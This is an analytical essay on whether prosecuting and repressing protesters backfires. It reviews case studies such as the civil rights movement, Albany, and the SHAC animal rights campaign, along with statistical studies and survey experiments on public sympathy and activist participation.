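Legal repression can also exhaust a large, well-organised movement. In *Criminal Courts and Political Protest*, Barkan (1980) used archives and interviews with six civil rights lawyers to study how American courts treated the southern civil rights movement and the anti-Vietnam War movement. In the South, officials used criminal charges to harass activists. The movement had to spend a great deal of time and money defending them, with little chance of acquittal.

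These trials were hard to turn into publicity. Few lawyers were able and willing to take the cases, and a long political trial would have taken up much of their time. Organisations such as the Legal Defense Fund also wanted to win constitutional precedents on appeal, so they discouraged defendants from using the courtroom as a platform.

Barkan later compared protest campaigns in several southern communities. In Albany, Georgia, and Danville, Virginia, officials relied on arrests, bail and the courts and mostly avoided open violence, and the civil rights campaigns failed. In Birmingham and Selma, the authorities used violence in front of the national press, and the campaigns succeeded. Success here means that a campaign achieved its aims, not that it changed public opinion or votes, which Omar Wasow examined in later research on the civil rights era.

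Albany is an example of how quiet the failure could be. In the summer of 1962, the journalist Pat Watters attended a mass meeting in a packed church there and was overwhelmed by the singing. When Watters returned to the church about six months later, some thirty people were listening to an elderly woman trying to coax them into a march on City Hall.

Differences other than the methods officials used may also help explain why Albany failed and Birmingham succeeded. Scanlan (2001) describes in *Fight the Power* how Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference stumbled into the Albany campaign while looking for a way to dramatise racial injustice. By the time it went to Birmingham in 1963, it had learned from that defeat and could choose a city whose police were likely to overreact. Barkan's explanation is still plausible, because arrests and bail drained the movement of people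 and money whether or not anyone outside the city noticed.

Courts do not always have this effect. Barkan found that antiwar defendants met much less hostility. Judges sometimes let them present political and moral arguments, and juries were far more willing to acquit than Southern juries. A trial could therefore help the movement mobilise, but defendants had to choose how to argue their case. A technical defence might keep them out of prison without addressing the war, while a political defence might let them argue against the war but send them to prison. Whether prosecution weakens a movement seems to depend a good deal on the judge and jury.

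### Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty

The civil rights campaigns that Barkan studied belonged to the mainstream of their movement, whereas Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) was on the radical flank of the British animal rights movement. SHAC's leaders received some of the longest sentences of any protesters in modern Britain. If long sentences alone made the public sympathise with radicals, the effect would probably appear in this case.

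SHAC began in 1999 as a campaign to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, then the world's largest contractor for animal testing. Ellefsen and Busher (2020), in *The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign*, reconstructed the campaign's history from documents, observation of two trials and interviews, including twenty with activists who had helped organise it. Most of them had been to prison.

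The campaign had an open wing, which held demonstrations and published information about targets, and an underground wing, which damaged property and threatened people. Both pressured Huntingdon's shareholders, customers and suppliers. More than 250 companies cut ties with Huntingdon, and by early 2001 it was close to collapse. An American investment firm and then the Bank of England rescued it.

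The methods were often frightening. Activists set fire to cars in people's driveways, threatened their children and sent letters to their neighbours accusing them of being paedophiles. In February 2001 someone hit Huntingdon's chief executive over the head with a pick-axe handle outside his home, an attack that SHAC's spokesperson condemned. In 2004 an underground group outside the SHAC campaign stole the remains of a woman whose son-in-law part-owned a farm breeding guinea pigs for experiments. The farm gave in, but the public was appalled, and the condemnation spread to SHAC.

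The state responded with new laws, more intelligence work and longer sentences. *Successes and Failures of Policing Animals Rights Extremism in the UK 2004-2010* (Mills, 2013) describes a coordinated effort by the government, the police and the targeted industries after 2004. On 1 May 2007, police sent 700 officers to raid 32 addresses in Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium, and arrested SHAC's founders and 27 other people. Prosecutors charged 15 of them with conspiracy to blackmail, which carries a maximum sentence of 14 years.

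The Independent's *Animal rights activists jailed for blackmail* reports that the judge who sentenced seven activists accepted that their beliefs were genuine and that they had a right to protest. But he called SHAC "a hypocritical scam" that hid an intention to terrorise companies and their staff. *Crackdown on Anti-Corporate Dissent*, by the campaigning research group Corporate Watch, puts the sentences of SHAC activists at 50 years in total. Some defendants also received lifelong bans on protesting against animal experiments, which Corporate Watch described as the first of their kind in Britain.

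The United States prosecuted SHAC's American branch too. In 2006 a federal jury in New Jersey convicted the organisation and six activists, who received sentences of one to six years. Later that year, Congress broadened the law prosecutors had used and renamed it the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act.

There is little sign that any of this made the British public sympathetic. An earlier study by Ellefsen, summarised in Faunalytics' *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The ‘Radical Flank Effect’*, found that public approval of SHAC fell as violence by its supporters increased, which let the government repress the campaign with relatively little opposition. The study relied on interviews with activists and Huntingdon executives, so it is weaker evidence about public opinion than a series of polls would be.

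Corporate Watch, which sided with the defendants, instead blames a national police unit for issuing press releases that portrayed activists as extremists and obscured the political nature of the prosecutions. In Hess and Martin's terms, this would be devaluation and reinterpretation. The police may well have influenced the coverage, but people who knew about the arson and the threats to children would have considered the blackmail serious without the press releases.

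According to Faunalytics, companies often said they had dropped Huntingdon for ethical reasons, while Huntingdon's own people said the companies had been afraid of the underground activists. So the underground wing helped SHAC's open campaign win concessions from business, a positive flank effect of a kind, but it also reduced public support for the campaign and attracted repression. As the state put more pressure on SHAC, companies became less afraid and began to deal with Huntingdon again.

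### Who else paid for the crackdown

The imprisonment of SHAC's "moderates" is only weak evidence that the state punishes moderates for what a radical flank does. Faunalytics reports that the police directed their repression at these activists, who had not denounced the radicals, and presents this as a consequence of belonging to the same campaign. But they were themselves radical compared with most animal rights groups. Ellefsen and Busher note that this open wing of the campaign held intimidating protests outside people's homes, and that the trial showed some members of SHAC's organisation had also taken part in underground actions.

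The change in the law is better evidence of spillover. The Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005 created special offences to protect animal research organisations. Simon Dally, a lawyer who had represented animal rights campaigners, wrote for the campaign group Animal Aid that it and another lawful group, the BUAV, had won an amendment to protect peaceful protesters. He still feared that the law could make it a crime to hand out leaflets or speak through a megaphone. Benjamin Newton, a barrister, objected in *Off balance* that the act turned protesters' minor offences into serious crimes. Both were arguing against the law, and neither counted how many lawful protesters the police had charged under it. But peaceful groups had to lobby for an exemption, which shows that the measures reached beyond SHAC.

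*The Unintended Consequences of Escalated Repression* (Ellefsen, 2021) found that the crackdown discouraged lawful protest, pushed some activists towards more radical action and, for a time, left SHAC's targets worse off. In the interviews that Ellefsen and Busher used, one former organiser recalled that underground actions became more frequent and more serious as the police clamped down on the open campaign. Another reasoned that if shouting outside a laboratory could get activists arrested, they might as well do something more militant.

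The people recalling this have an interest in blaming the state, and the order of events only partly supports their account. The attack on the chief executive came nine months before a court first imprisoned SHAC's founders, for six months, in November 2001. Later events fit their account better. The pharmaceutical industry's association counted 32 threatening visits to company directors' homes in the first three months of 2004, up from 10 in all of 2003. Serious attacks in mainland Europe increased in 2009, after the big raids.

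Participation fell over the longer term. Police statistics show that both lawful and unlawful protests by the militant part of the movement declined steadily between 2006 and 2010, and SHAC announced its end in 2014, citing government repression. The decline seems to have resulted from deterrence and the loss of experienced organisers to prison, though fatigue and failure also contributed. Several activists told Ellefsen and Busher that they had come to think they needed the public on their side.

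By then the wider animal rights movement was heavily criticising SHAC, and a newer generation was promoting veganism and protesting openly and peacefully. The movement may have been better off without its most militant wing. But nobody appears to have measured whether support for moderate groups rose after the convictions, and veganism might have spread anyway.

The legal restrictions outlasted the campaign. LSE's *Nathan Whetton on the Labour government further restricting animal rights protests* (2026) links a new amendment aimed at animal rights protesters with the approach of the Labour government of the 2000s. More than two dozen Labour MPs rebelled against the amendment, according to *Starmer's 'sneaky' animal rights protest ban*, an opinion piece in The Ecologist opposing the change. The law is hard to attribute to SHAC alone, because it passed more than a decade after SHAC closed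 and British governments had restricted many other kinds of protest in the meantime.

### What dramatic cases leave out

Like the cases above, most of those that Martin studied in *Justice Ignited* are well known because something dramatic happened. Such cases can show how a backfire develops, but not how likely one is. For example, even if cameras were present at nine out of ten famous backfires, filming may have made only a small difference to whether repression backfired, because there may have been hundreds of other filmed arrests that nobody remembers.

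Comparing each backfire with a case that did not backfire reduces this problem but does not remove it. Hess and Martin already knew the outcomes when they chose the cases for comparison. The atrocities in Kenya and the early massacres in East Timor were also on a huge scale, and historians later investigated them at length. They poorly represent the ordinary case in which punishment does not backfire, such as when a magistrate fines a dozen trespassers and the local paper covers it briefly.

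SHAC and Albany are useful cases because the repression largely worked, but they also attracted researchers because they were unusual, SHAC for its militancy and Albany for King's involvement. Routine prosecutions have received much less attention. *Criminal Prosecution and the Legal Control of Protest* (2006) says that scholars had neglected protest trials since some early work twenty to thirty years before, even though these trials are a normal part of many campaigns.

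## Statistical studies of what follows repression

Some researchers have counted large numbers of events or surveyed many activists, because well-known cases can't show how often punishment backfires. Davenport and Loyle (2012), in *The States Must Be Crazy*, point out a puzzle in this research. Dissent reliably leads governments to repress, but dissent sometimes grows after repression and sometimes shrinks.

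Much of the research is about massacres and armed rebellions, and very little is about trials. The studies usually measure participation or the number of protests or attacks, and seldom measure sympathy.

### Violent flanks in nonviolent campaigns

Tompkins (2015), in *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns*, studied repression and participation together with radical flanks, which are violent groups that pursue the same goal as a nonviolent campaign. She selected campaigns from NAVCO 2.0, a dataset on campaigns with very large aims, such as overthrowing a government or ending an occupation. All the campaigns she chose were mainly nonviolent, but some had a radical flank. She used regressions, which estimate how far two things vary together once other differences are held constant.

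Tompkins found that campaigns with a radical flank were more likely to face state repression, and that the repression was harsher. Her most significant result was that mobilisation after repression was lower in these campaigns. But she did not find that a radical flank necessarily harmed a campaign's overall progress towards its goal.

One would expect spillover to lower mobilisation. If a few armed people provoke a crackdown, ordinary marchers may decide that the streets have become too dangerous. They may also leave because the violence disgusts them, which would be a negative flank effect that doesn't depend on the state's response. The order of events is uncertain too, since some groups take up arms because a government is already harsh or because the peaceful campaign is fading.

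Participation could fall without a visible slowdown in the campaign if the radical flank also did something useful, such as making the government keener to negotiate with moderates. Progress may also be too hard to measure for a modest harm to show up. In a later review, *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2023) judged that organised armed violence appears to reduce an otherwise nonviolent movement's chances of success, but that the evidence on unarmed violence, such as rioting, was more ambiguous.

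None of these campaigns is much like a dispute over oil licences in a democracy. A government fighting for survival has more reason to use force than one dealing with blocked roads, and armed groups frighten people more than sit-down protests do.

### Massacres and the threshold for suppression

Survivors of a massacre are likely to be both outraged and afraid, so it isn't obvious whether they will protest again. *After the Massacre* (Francisco, 2004) examined 31 brutal acts of repression and measured participation in later protests against the killing.

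Dissidents usually managed to mobilise after a massacre. News of it generally spread far enough, and the leaders either survived or were immediately replaced. In most cases, the dissidents also changed tactics to avoid being attacked again. But Francisco found that further repression reduced the protests, while a lack of it increased them.

This is more favourable to backfire than Martin's view that most violence against peaceful protesters does not produce it. Case selection may explain part of the difference, since researchers can easily miss massacres that drew little reaction, like the unfilmed ones in East Timor.

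In *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, Zhukov (2022) offers a way to reconcile the conflicting results. He argues that repression increases opposition activity at low and moderate levels but suppresses it beyond a certain threshold. He assumes that civilians in a civil war are driven mainly by survival rather than outrage, so they support whichever side is less dangerous to support. Each side therefore tries to make helping the other more dangerous. Once the government kills or captures rebels faster than they can recruit, the rebellion collapses, even if the government has killed more innocent people.

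Zhukov tested this on Chechnya between 2000 and 2012, using incident reports from Memorial, a Russian human rights organisation. The data contained 35,130 incidents of government violence, from arrests to air strikes, and 9,451 incidents of rebel violence. He grouped the incidents by district and month, then estimated how many rebel attacks followed each level of government activity. Because governments do not repress at random, he gave less weight to months in which government violence was at the level local conditions predicted.

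In one version of the analysis, a month without government violence led to fewer than one rebel attack in the average district. A month with 100 government operations led to 18 attacks, and a month with 250 again led to fewer than one. A second version, which allowed for a sudden break, put it at 187 operations a month.

The precise numbers should be treated with caution. The second version predicts 297 rebel attacks just below the threshold, but no district ever recorded more than 64 in a month. Government operations averaged 17 a month, so the estimates for very high levels are based on only a few months.

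Zhukov then repeated the analysis with four datasets covering conflicts in 71 countries. Rebel violence followed the same pattern of rising and then falling in 60% to 96% of countries, depending on the dataset and the method. He also compared countries where people could discuss politics freely when the conflict began with countries where they could not. With the sudden-break method, repression only ever increased rebel violence in 45% of the freer countries and 20% of the others. With the smooth-curve method, the figures were 5% and 3%, so the difference may depend on the choice of model.

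The outcome measured here is armed attacks, in places where neutrality could get people killed. The finding therefore does not show that democracies, which stay far below the threshold, can only inflame protest by punishing it. Someone deciding whether to join a road blockade in London is not looking for protection from either side, and a few months in prison may be enough to deter them.

### Protest, news coverage and votes in the 1960s

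Omar Wasow's 2020 study of black-led protest in the United States bears more directly on democratic politics. Its main outcome was the Democratic share of the presidential vote in 1964, 1968 and 1972. Wasow treated this share as a sign of support for the coalition that favoured civil rights, so it is closer to a measure of support for a policy than of sympathy for protesters.

He compared counties that had a protest within 100 miles during the two years before an election with similar counties that did not. Many of the comparisons used only counties that were at least 90% white, so the results mostly reflected how white people voted. Nearby nonviolent protests raised the Democratic vote share by about 1.6 percentage points. Protests in which protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

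Violent protests may have broken out in places that were already turning against the Democrats, so Wasow used rainfall to isolate the effect of the protests. Riots followed the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968, but rain kept people off the streets in some places. Rain in April should have had no other effect on the November election, so it worked somewhat like a lottery that decided which areas had riots. Wasow estimated by this method that violent protest lowered the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in counties that were at least 90% white. Rain in the days before the assassination, or later in April when few riots took place, had no detectable connection with the vote.

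More ordinary comparisons for the same month put the loss at 1.6 to 1.8 points, so the evidence that there was a loss is stronger than the evidence for its exact size. Even a loss of about two points could have mattered. Wasow simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the April riots, and the Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of them.

Wasow also studied how newspapers covered police violence, using a random sample of 500 protests and 3,213 articles about them. The articles tended to use the language of civil rights when police attacked peaceful protesters, and more often mentioned riots and disorder when protesters were violent and police held back. Police violence was also associated with more coverage. These findings fit Hess and Martin's account of how a violent attack on a peaceful march can backfire on the authorities.

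However, the study has an important gap on prosecutions, because Wasow counted police action as violent only if officers used physical force or equipment such as guns and tear gas. A peaceful mass arrest therefore counted the same as no violence. He also lacked county-level data on what people had read, and did not estimate how police violence changed their votes. It is plausible that beatings led to sympathetic news coverage, which then changed votes, but he did not test that whole sequence.

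Barkan attributed the failure of the Albany campaign to arrests and bail, which drained the movement. Wasow adds that in July 1962 some people in the crowd threw bricks and bottles at police who were deliberately showing restraint. The front page of the *New York Times* described angry protesters, and King called off further demonstrations for a day of penance. Albany's police chief therefore benefited from bad publicity for the protesters as well as from the courts.

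Haines found that white donors gave more to moderate civil rights organisations as radicalism grew. Wasow found that violent protest drove white voters away from the Democrats, the party associated with civil rights. Both findings could be right, because a few foundations and wealthy sympathisers may respond to a riot by funding moderates while millions of voters respond by wanting more police.

The results may not carry over to other periods. The political scientist Ryan Enos warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial attitudes have changed greatly since the 1960s, and that that decade's riots were far more destructive than more recent unrest.

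### Activists who were punished and activists who watched

A rise in protest after repression could mean that everyone in a group became more active, or that a few people did much more while others withdrew. *The Rebel Alliance Strikes Back* (Sullivan and Davenport, 2017) can distinguish between these because it uses records of what individual members of the Republic of New Africa did over time. The Republic of New Africa was a black nationalist organisation, founded in 1968, that wanted an independent state in the American South.

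The organisation as a whole challenged the authorities more after repression. Members who had experienced it became more likely to take part in later actions, while members who had not experienced it withdrew. The study is unusually valuable because it measured actual participation.

The result also shows how a crackdown can appear to backfire while weakening a group. If ten people stop coming to meetings and three others take part in twice as many actions, the police will record more trouble from a group with fewer active members. The group may then find it harder to survive the next round of arrests, and its remaining members are likely to be those most willing to take risks.

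Something similar happened in Algeria, where huge protests began in 2019 against President Abdelaziz Bouteflika. Robert Kubinec and his co-authors combined a record of massacres from the civil war of the 1990s with an online survey of 18,000 Algerians. This study also measured participation. In areas with a history of massacres, fear made people less likely to start protesting, but those who did start were more committed and kept going for longer.

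The most detailed recent evidence comes from a survey of people on the mailing list of Extinction Rebellion UK, a climate group known for blocking roads and bridges (Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues, 2026, *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions*). The group emailed 160,103 subscribers, and 1,375 gave usable answers between December 2024 and January 2025. Their median age was 63. About 34% said the authorities had put them under surveillance as climate protesters, 13% had been arrested, 7% fined and 1% jailed.

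The outcome was again participation, but respondents only rated their willingness to take part, on a five-point scale. One set of questions covered conventional actions such as demonstrations, boycotts and petitions, and the other covered rule-breaking actions, including blocking streets, occupying land, damaging property and acts likely to lead to serious jail time.

Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues gave each person one point for every kind of repression they had experienced. Each point was associated with a score about a third of a point higher on willingness to break rules, after the researchers controlled for past involvement, concern about the climate and beliefs about whether protest works. The repression score was the strongest predictor in the analysis, with a standardised effect of about 0.3, compared with about 0.2 for past involvement.

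The link was slightly negative for conventional protest, at a twentieth of a point, and it disappeared when the researchers changed which questions they included. But younger activists who had experienced repression were significantly less willing to take part in conventional action. The researchers suggest that younger people may have more to lose at work or may lose trust in lawful channels, but they say the finding was unexpected and needs replication.

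People who had directly experienced repression were also less afraid of how the justice system was treating climate protesters, and less fearful people were more willing to break rules. Earlier research in Hong Kong and Chile had also pointed to reduced fear as an explanation. But reduced fear accounts for very little of the British result. Multiplying the two links gives a standardised effect of about 0.007, roughly a fortieth of the direct association between repression and rule-breaking. The survey therefore leaves most of the link between arrest and defiance unexplained.

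Expecting repression was different from having experienced it. Respondents who thought climate protesters were likely to face surveillance, arrest, fines or jail were, overall, neither more nor less willing to act. Underneath that flat result, their emotions pulled in opposite directions:

- Outrage went with greater willingness to take both conventional and rule-breaking action.
- Contempt for the authorities' conduct went with greater willingness to break rules.
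- Fear went with less willingness to break rules, but had no link with conventional protest.

All these indirect links were small. The largest, from expecting repression through outrage to conventional protest, is probably between 0.02 and 0.06. A harsh new law could therefore frighten some activists and anger others without changing the average much.

According to Extinction Rebellion UK's *Repression Research*, a summary on the group's website, recent legislation seems to have inhibited non-disruptive protesters and emboldened disruptive ones. The survey gives only weak support to the claim about non-disruptive protesters, since neither fear nor the expectation of punishment reduced willingness to protest conventionally, and outrage increased it. The claim about disruptive protesters depends on whether arrest made people defiant or defiant people were more likely to get themselves arrested.

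### Why these results do not settle causation

The simplest explanation of the British survey's result is that people willing to break the law get arrested for breaking it. Someone who glued herself to a bridge in 2019 may have a criminal record and may also be willing to do it again, without the record having caused the willingness. The researchers controlled for how much people had taken part in past events, but not for whether they had broken the law there. They say that a survey taken at one point in time cannot establish cause.

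Studies of whole movements face a similar problem because governments choose when to repress. A government that sees a movement gaining recruits may crack down because it expects larger protests. If those protests then happen, the crackdown will seem to have caused them. The opposite bias can arise when police wait until a group is weak and then take credit for its collapse. Ritter and colleagues argue that protest after repression should count as backlash only if it would not have happened without the repression. Nobody can observe that alternative, so researchers need a good substitute for it.

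Zhukov's weighting helps only with conditions he could measure, which don't include an official's private forecast of the next month's attacks. Wasow's use of rainfall is more convincing, but it tests the effect of riots, not repression. To study prosecutions, researchers might use courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random, comparing activists who happened to face a severe judge with similar activists who faced a lenient one.

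People who give up are also easy to miss. An activist who unsubscribed from every climate mailing list because of a night in a police cell could not have received Extinction Rebellion's invitation. Fewer than 1% of those who did receive it ended up in the final sample, and they were probably among the more committed. Missing those who quit makes repression look more galvanising than it is. The study of the Republic of New Africa has less of this problem because its records show members withdrawing.

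The survey also measured intentions rather than actions. It is easy to say in an anonymous survey that one would risk jail, and some people will say so to express solidarity or anger. Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues note that intentions generally predict behaviour well, but accept that measuring them is no substitute for observing behaviour. Only about 1% of the sample, perhaps a dozen people, had been to jail, so the survey is mainly about surveillance, arrest and fines. It can't show how activists respond to prison terms of several years, such as those British courts have given to organisers of climate protests.

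### Resolve, sympathy and covert action

Even if punishment strengthens activists' resolve, the public may feel no sympathy for them. Extinction Rebellion's subscribers already supported the cause, and many had friends who had been through the courts, so they may see an arrest as an attack on their own community. Outsiders who read about the same arrest have no such tie. Researchers have used survey experiments to test how outsiders judge punished protesters.

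More resolve could even lose a movement sympathy, because arrested activists who move on to more disruptive tactics may alienate people who would otherwise have thought their punishment excessive. Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, citing evidence that disruptive protest polarises people outside a movement. For moderates, a smaller but more militant flank could be worse than a larger one whose members mostly sit in roads.

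Long prison sentences may also push some activists from open disruption to secret sabotage. People who block a road usually wait for the police, and their willingness to accept arrest is part of their appeal to the public. But an activist who faces years in prison for sitting on a motorway may decide that cutting a cable at night is more effective and less likely to end in court.

There is only thin evidence that repression pushes activists into covert action. Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues cite press reports of British climate activists acting covertly against fossil fuel companies to avoid punishment. They say the evidence that repression legitimises disruption among climate activists is anecdotal. Their survey asked whether people would be willing to damage property, but not whether they would be willing to do it secretly. It also grouped property damage with actions likely to end in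 arrest, which a saboteur would try to avoid. Former SHAC activists also recalled becoming more militant as the police closed in, though they had reason to blame the police.

Research on other groups makes the shift plausible. Ritter and colleagues cite several studies in which activists changed their tactics because repression had made them aware that the state was watching them. Jämte and Ellefsen, in *The Consequences of Soft Repression*, asked activists in several radical groups how labelling and stigma had affected them. Many had begun to police their own behaviour, but labelling and stigma sometimes failed to demobilise the most militant and clandestine groups, which were the main targets. Such pressure may therefore quieten the people least likely to commit sabotage and have little effect on those who already work in secret.

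## Experiments on how the public judges punished protesters

In real cases, the effect of a punishment on public opinion is hard to isolate because people hear about the protest, the trial and the arguments over both at about the same time. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read different versions of a short text, known as a vignette.

### Strict and lenient treatment of the Last Generation

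The most direct test took place in Germany. In *Radical Climate Movements*, Sprengholz and Meier (2024) surveyed 1,132 adults in November 2023 about the Last Generation, the road-blocking climate group that police had raided earlier that year. When first asked about the federal government's climate policy, about 39% of participants thought it did not go far enough, 36% thought it went too far, and the rest were satisfied or did not care.

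Everyone then read the same description of the group's demands and tactics. Half next read that the state was treating the group strictly. In this version, politicians condemned the activists, and a Berlin court had sentenced one of them to eight months in prison for repeated road blockades. The other half read that the state was treating the group leniently. Politicians showed some understanding, one court had ruled that activists did not have to pay the costs of their blockades, and another had dropped proceedings against three members. Sprengholz and Meier based both versions on real news reports and social media posts.

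The main outcome was support for the radical group, measured by donations. Participants decided how they would split €100 between themselves and the Last Generation if they won a draw, and the researchers carried out one participant's decision. This is a more demanding test of support than asking for an opinion, although people may give away winnings more freely than wages.

People who wanted more climate policy donated slightly less after reading about strict treatment (d = 0.18, where d is the difference as a share of a standard deviation), although Sprengholz and Meier had expected them to donate more. The drop was not quite statistically significant (p = .056), so it could be due to chance, but the result makes a sizeable rise unlikely. Among people who wanted less climate policy, reading about strict treatment significantly reduced donations (d = 0.27). Approval of the group's protests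 barely differed between the two versions.

One reason is that few people found the strict treatment unjust. People of every opinion on climate policy rated it more appropriate than the lenient treatment. Even among those who wanted more climate policy and thought the state had been strict, only 39% thought its response inappropriate. Many people also did not find the treatment especially strict. Only 47% of those who wanted more climate policy and read the strict version rated the state's response as strict.

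The two versions also differed in more than the punishment. The strict one combined a prison sentence with insults from politicians, including a Green who called the protests elitist. This mixed what Hess and Martin call repression and devaluation, so the insults may have reduced donations beyond any effect of the prison sentence. The experiment also had no group that read nothing about the state's response, so it is unclear whether strictness lowered donations or leniency raised them.

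Sprengholz and Meier then did an exploratory analysis of how donations varied with participants' own judgements of the state's response. Donations were highest among the few people who found it both strict and inappropriate. Among people who gave the highest rating for strictness, each step towards "very inappropriate" on a seven-point scale went with about €5 more for the group, a predicted gap of about €32 between the ends of the scale.

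The correlation between perceived injustice and donations does not show that unjust punishment raises money, because the researchers randomly assigned the text that people read but not their reactions to it. A woman whose brother belongs to the Last Generation would probably call an eight-month sentence outrageous and give the group the full €100, but she might have given just as much if the court had let him off. Her loyalty to her brother would explain both answers. To test whether a sense of injustice raises donations, researchers would have to vary it at random, perhaps by telling a randomly chosen half of the participants that courts usually impose only a fine for the same offence.

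### Attacks by drivers

A court sentence may look too official to arouse much sympathy. Violence by angry motorists lacks that authority, and Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, tested whether it would make people more favourable to road-blockers. In June 2023 they recruited 1,698 people in Germany, mainly through social media and a list of email addresses. Each read one of three versions of an invented news report about a climate protest near the transport ministry in Berlin. The activists either demonstrated in a park, blocked the street, or blocked the street and faced violence from drivers.

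Average support for the activists' actions was 8.0 out of 11 for the demonstration in the park, 5.9 for the blockade and 5.6 for the blockade with violence. The difference between the two blockades was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction to what the researchers had predicted. Support for the activists' demands was about the same in all three versions, as were feelings towards the Last Generation and the moderate group Fridays for Future.

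Green voters rated the activists' actions lower when drivers attacked the activists than when the activists only blocked the road, although an attack might have been expected to increase their support. Joly and colleagues examined eight subgroups, so this result may be due to chance.

The experiment is weaker evidence about sympathy for the victims, because participants rated the activists' actions and demands. Someone could be appalled by a driver who drags a protester across the tarmac and still think the protester should not have been there. For ethical reasons, the researchers also kept the violence milder than some real attacks by drivers. Their sample was two-thirds male and leaned left, though the results were similar in most subgroups.

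### Police in riot gear

The state's response can also change what people think the protesters did. In *How Police Behavior Shapes Perceptions of Protests*, English and colleagues (2025) showed 2,710 Americans a news story about a Black Lives Matter march, with a photograph of peaceful protesters. Half also read a sentence about a heavy police presence and saw a picture of armed police behind barricades. The story described no violence.

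People who saw the police were more likely to think that the event was violent (by 0.15 points on a five-point scale), that the protesters had violent intentions (0.21) and that they were out to cause trouble (0.15). These shifts are small, but they came from one sentence and one picture. The last shift was about as large as the gap on that question between people over 60 and everyone else.

The participants presumably thought that so many police would not have turned out without cause. That is sometimes true. English and colleagues also compiled records of more than 1,000 Black Lives Matter protests between 2014 and 2017, and found that police were more likely to attend and make arrests when protesters blocked highways. But the protest features they recorded, such as size and tactics, explained less than a third of the variation in police response. Police could respond very differently to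 two similar marches, so riot gear was a poor guide to what the marchers had done.

White participants drew this inference, but black participants seemingly did not, perhaps because they trusted the police less. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and only 331 participants identified solely as black. The difference between black participants and everyone else was statistically significant on only one of the three questions.

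Support for the protesters did not change significantly, and neither did willingness to attend a similar protest or get involved with a similar group. English and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure to such images could eventually reduce support, but they did not test this.

These results are compatible with Wasow's finding that newspapers wrote more sympathetically about civil rights when police attacked peaceful marchers, because the police in this experiment did not attack anyone. A line of officers in helmets may make a march look dangerous without making the marchers look like victims. The same could be true of heavy security at a trial, though that would need its own experiment.

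### Who the protesters are

An experiment in Russia varied the identity of the protesters, which the German and American experiments had kept the same. In February and March 2021, 3,569 Russians first rated how much they liked five groups: supporters of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, LGBT groups, nationalists, communists and coal miners. Each participant then read that one of these groups, chosen at random, had held a large, peaceful protest in Moscow that caused a traffic jam. In some versions, the government let the protest continue. In others, it ordered the police to suppress the protest, and they arrested more than 300 people and put 42 in hospital with serious injuries.

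The main outcome was approval of the government's response, roughly the reverse of sympathy for the punished. When police suppressed a group that respondents strongly disliked, 61% approved and 18% were indifferent. When respondents disliked the group somewhat, 36% approved and 33% were indifferent. Approval fell to 20% for groups they had no strong feelings about. When they liked the group, about 55% disapproved of the crackdown.

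People who strongly disliked a group thought less of the government's response when it let the group's protest continue than when it sent in the police. They seemed to know that suppressing a peaceful march violated the marchers' rights, but they gave more weight to law and order, while respondents who liked the marchers gave more weight to those rights.

The researchers randomized which group protested but could not randomize how people felt about that group. Someone who detests LGBT groups may also be more supportive of harsh policing in general. However, the pattern appeared among both supporters of the ruling party and people who had voted for other parties, so loyalty to the government can't fully explain it.

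Even people who objected to the crackdown seldom turned against President Vladimir Putin, whose approval hardly changed whichever group the police had attacked. Outrage at repression may therefore not lead people to oppose those in charge, at least where a leader is already popular and people are used to seeing protesters beaten.

*The Effect of Protesters' Gender on Public Reactions to Protests* (Naunov 2024) varied the protesters' identity but kept their grievance the same. In October 2021, 1,350 Russians read about a protest over the worsening economy. The protesters were described as mostly men, mostly women, women who spoke as mothers and wives, or women who presented themselves as strong feminists. Participants rated how far the police would be justified in using arrests, tear gas, batons and rubber bullets.

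Participants tolerated these measures less against the mothers and wives than against the men, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale. They tolerated them almost equally against the feminists and the men, although they thought the feminists were less likely to become violent. They expected the feminists and the mothers and wives to be about equally peaceful, so fear of violence can't explain why they were more willing to see the police use force against the feminists.

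A second article reported that police had clashed with the protesters and that more than 20 protesters were in hospital. The authorities blamed violent protesters, while a protest leader insisted that the march had been peaceful. Participants now thought the feminists had been more violent than the mothers, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale. The authorities' account was the same in both cases, but participants believed it more readily about the feminists.

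Naunov attributes this to moral judgement. Participants saw the feminists as more immoral than the mothers, and in a statistical analysis this accounted for over 70% of the difference in their tolerance for repressing the two groups. The explanation is plausible, but Naunov had not planned the analysis in advance, and it has the same weakness as the German one. Participants were not randomly assigned to see feminists as immoral, so something else about the participants might explain both their moral judgement and their tolerance of force.

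Naunov also offered participants a petition against the repression, a modest form of real participation. The odds of signing were about 27% higher among people who had read about mothers and wives than among those who had read about men or feminists. Naunov warns that a movement that tried to exploit this by putting mothers at the front could alienate feminists and younger women, and strengthen the idea that some women deserve protection more than others.

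### What the charge suggests about the defendant

In *Disguised Repression*, Pan, Xu and Xu studied how a criminal charge shapes people's first impression of a defendant. In 2022 they asked 1,065 people in China to read about an unnamed public figure who had criticised the government online. Some participants read nothing about any punishment. The others read that the critic had received three years in prison for one of three offences: spreading harmful information, evading tax or soliciting prostitutes. Only the first charge punished the criticism itself.

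All three charges reduced support for the critic, but tax evasion and soliciting prostitutes reduced it more than spreading harmful information did. These two non-political charges also made people more likely to think the arrest reasonable and less willing to express solidarity on social media, a measure of intended participation. The sentence was the same in every case, so these differences came from the charge. Participants also thought the critic less moral after a non-political charge, and Pan and colleagues favour this explanation.

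They then looked for the same pattern in 13.7 million posts on the social media site Weibo about 28 critics, most of whom the Chinese authorities arrested in 2013. Before the arrests, about 40% of posts supported the critics, whichever kind of charge they later faced. Afterwards, support rose to 58% for critics facing political charges and fell to 28% for those facing non-political ones.

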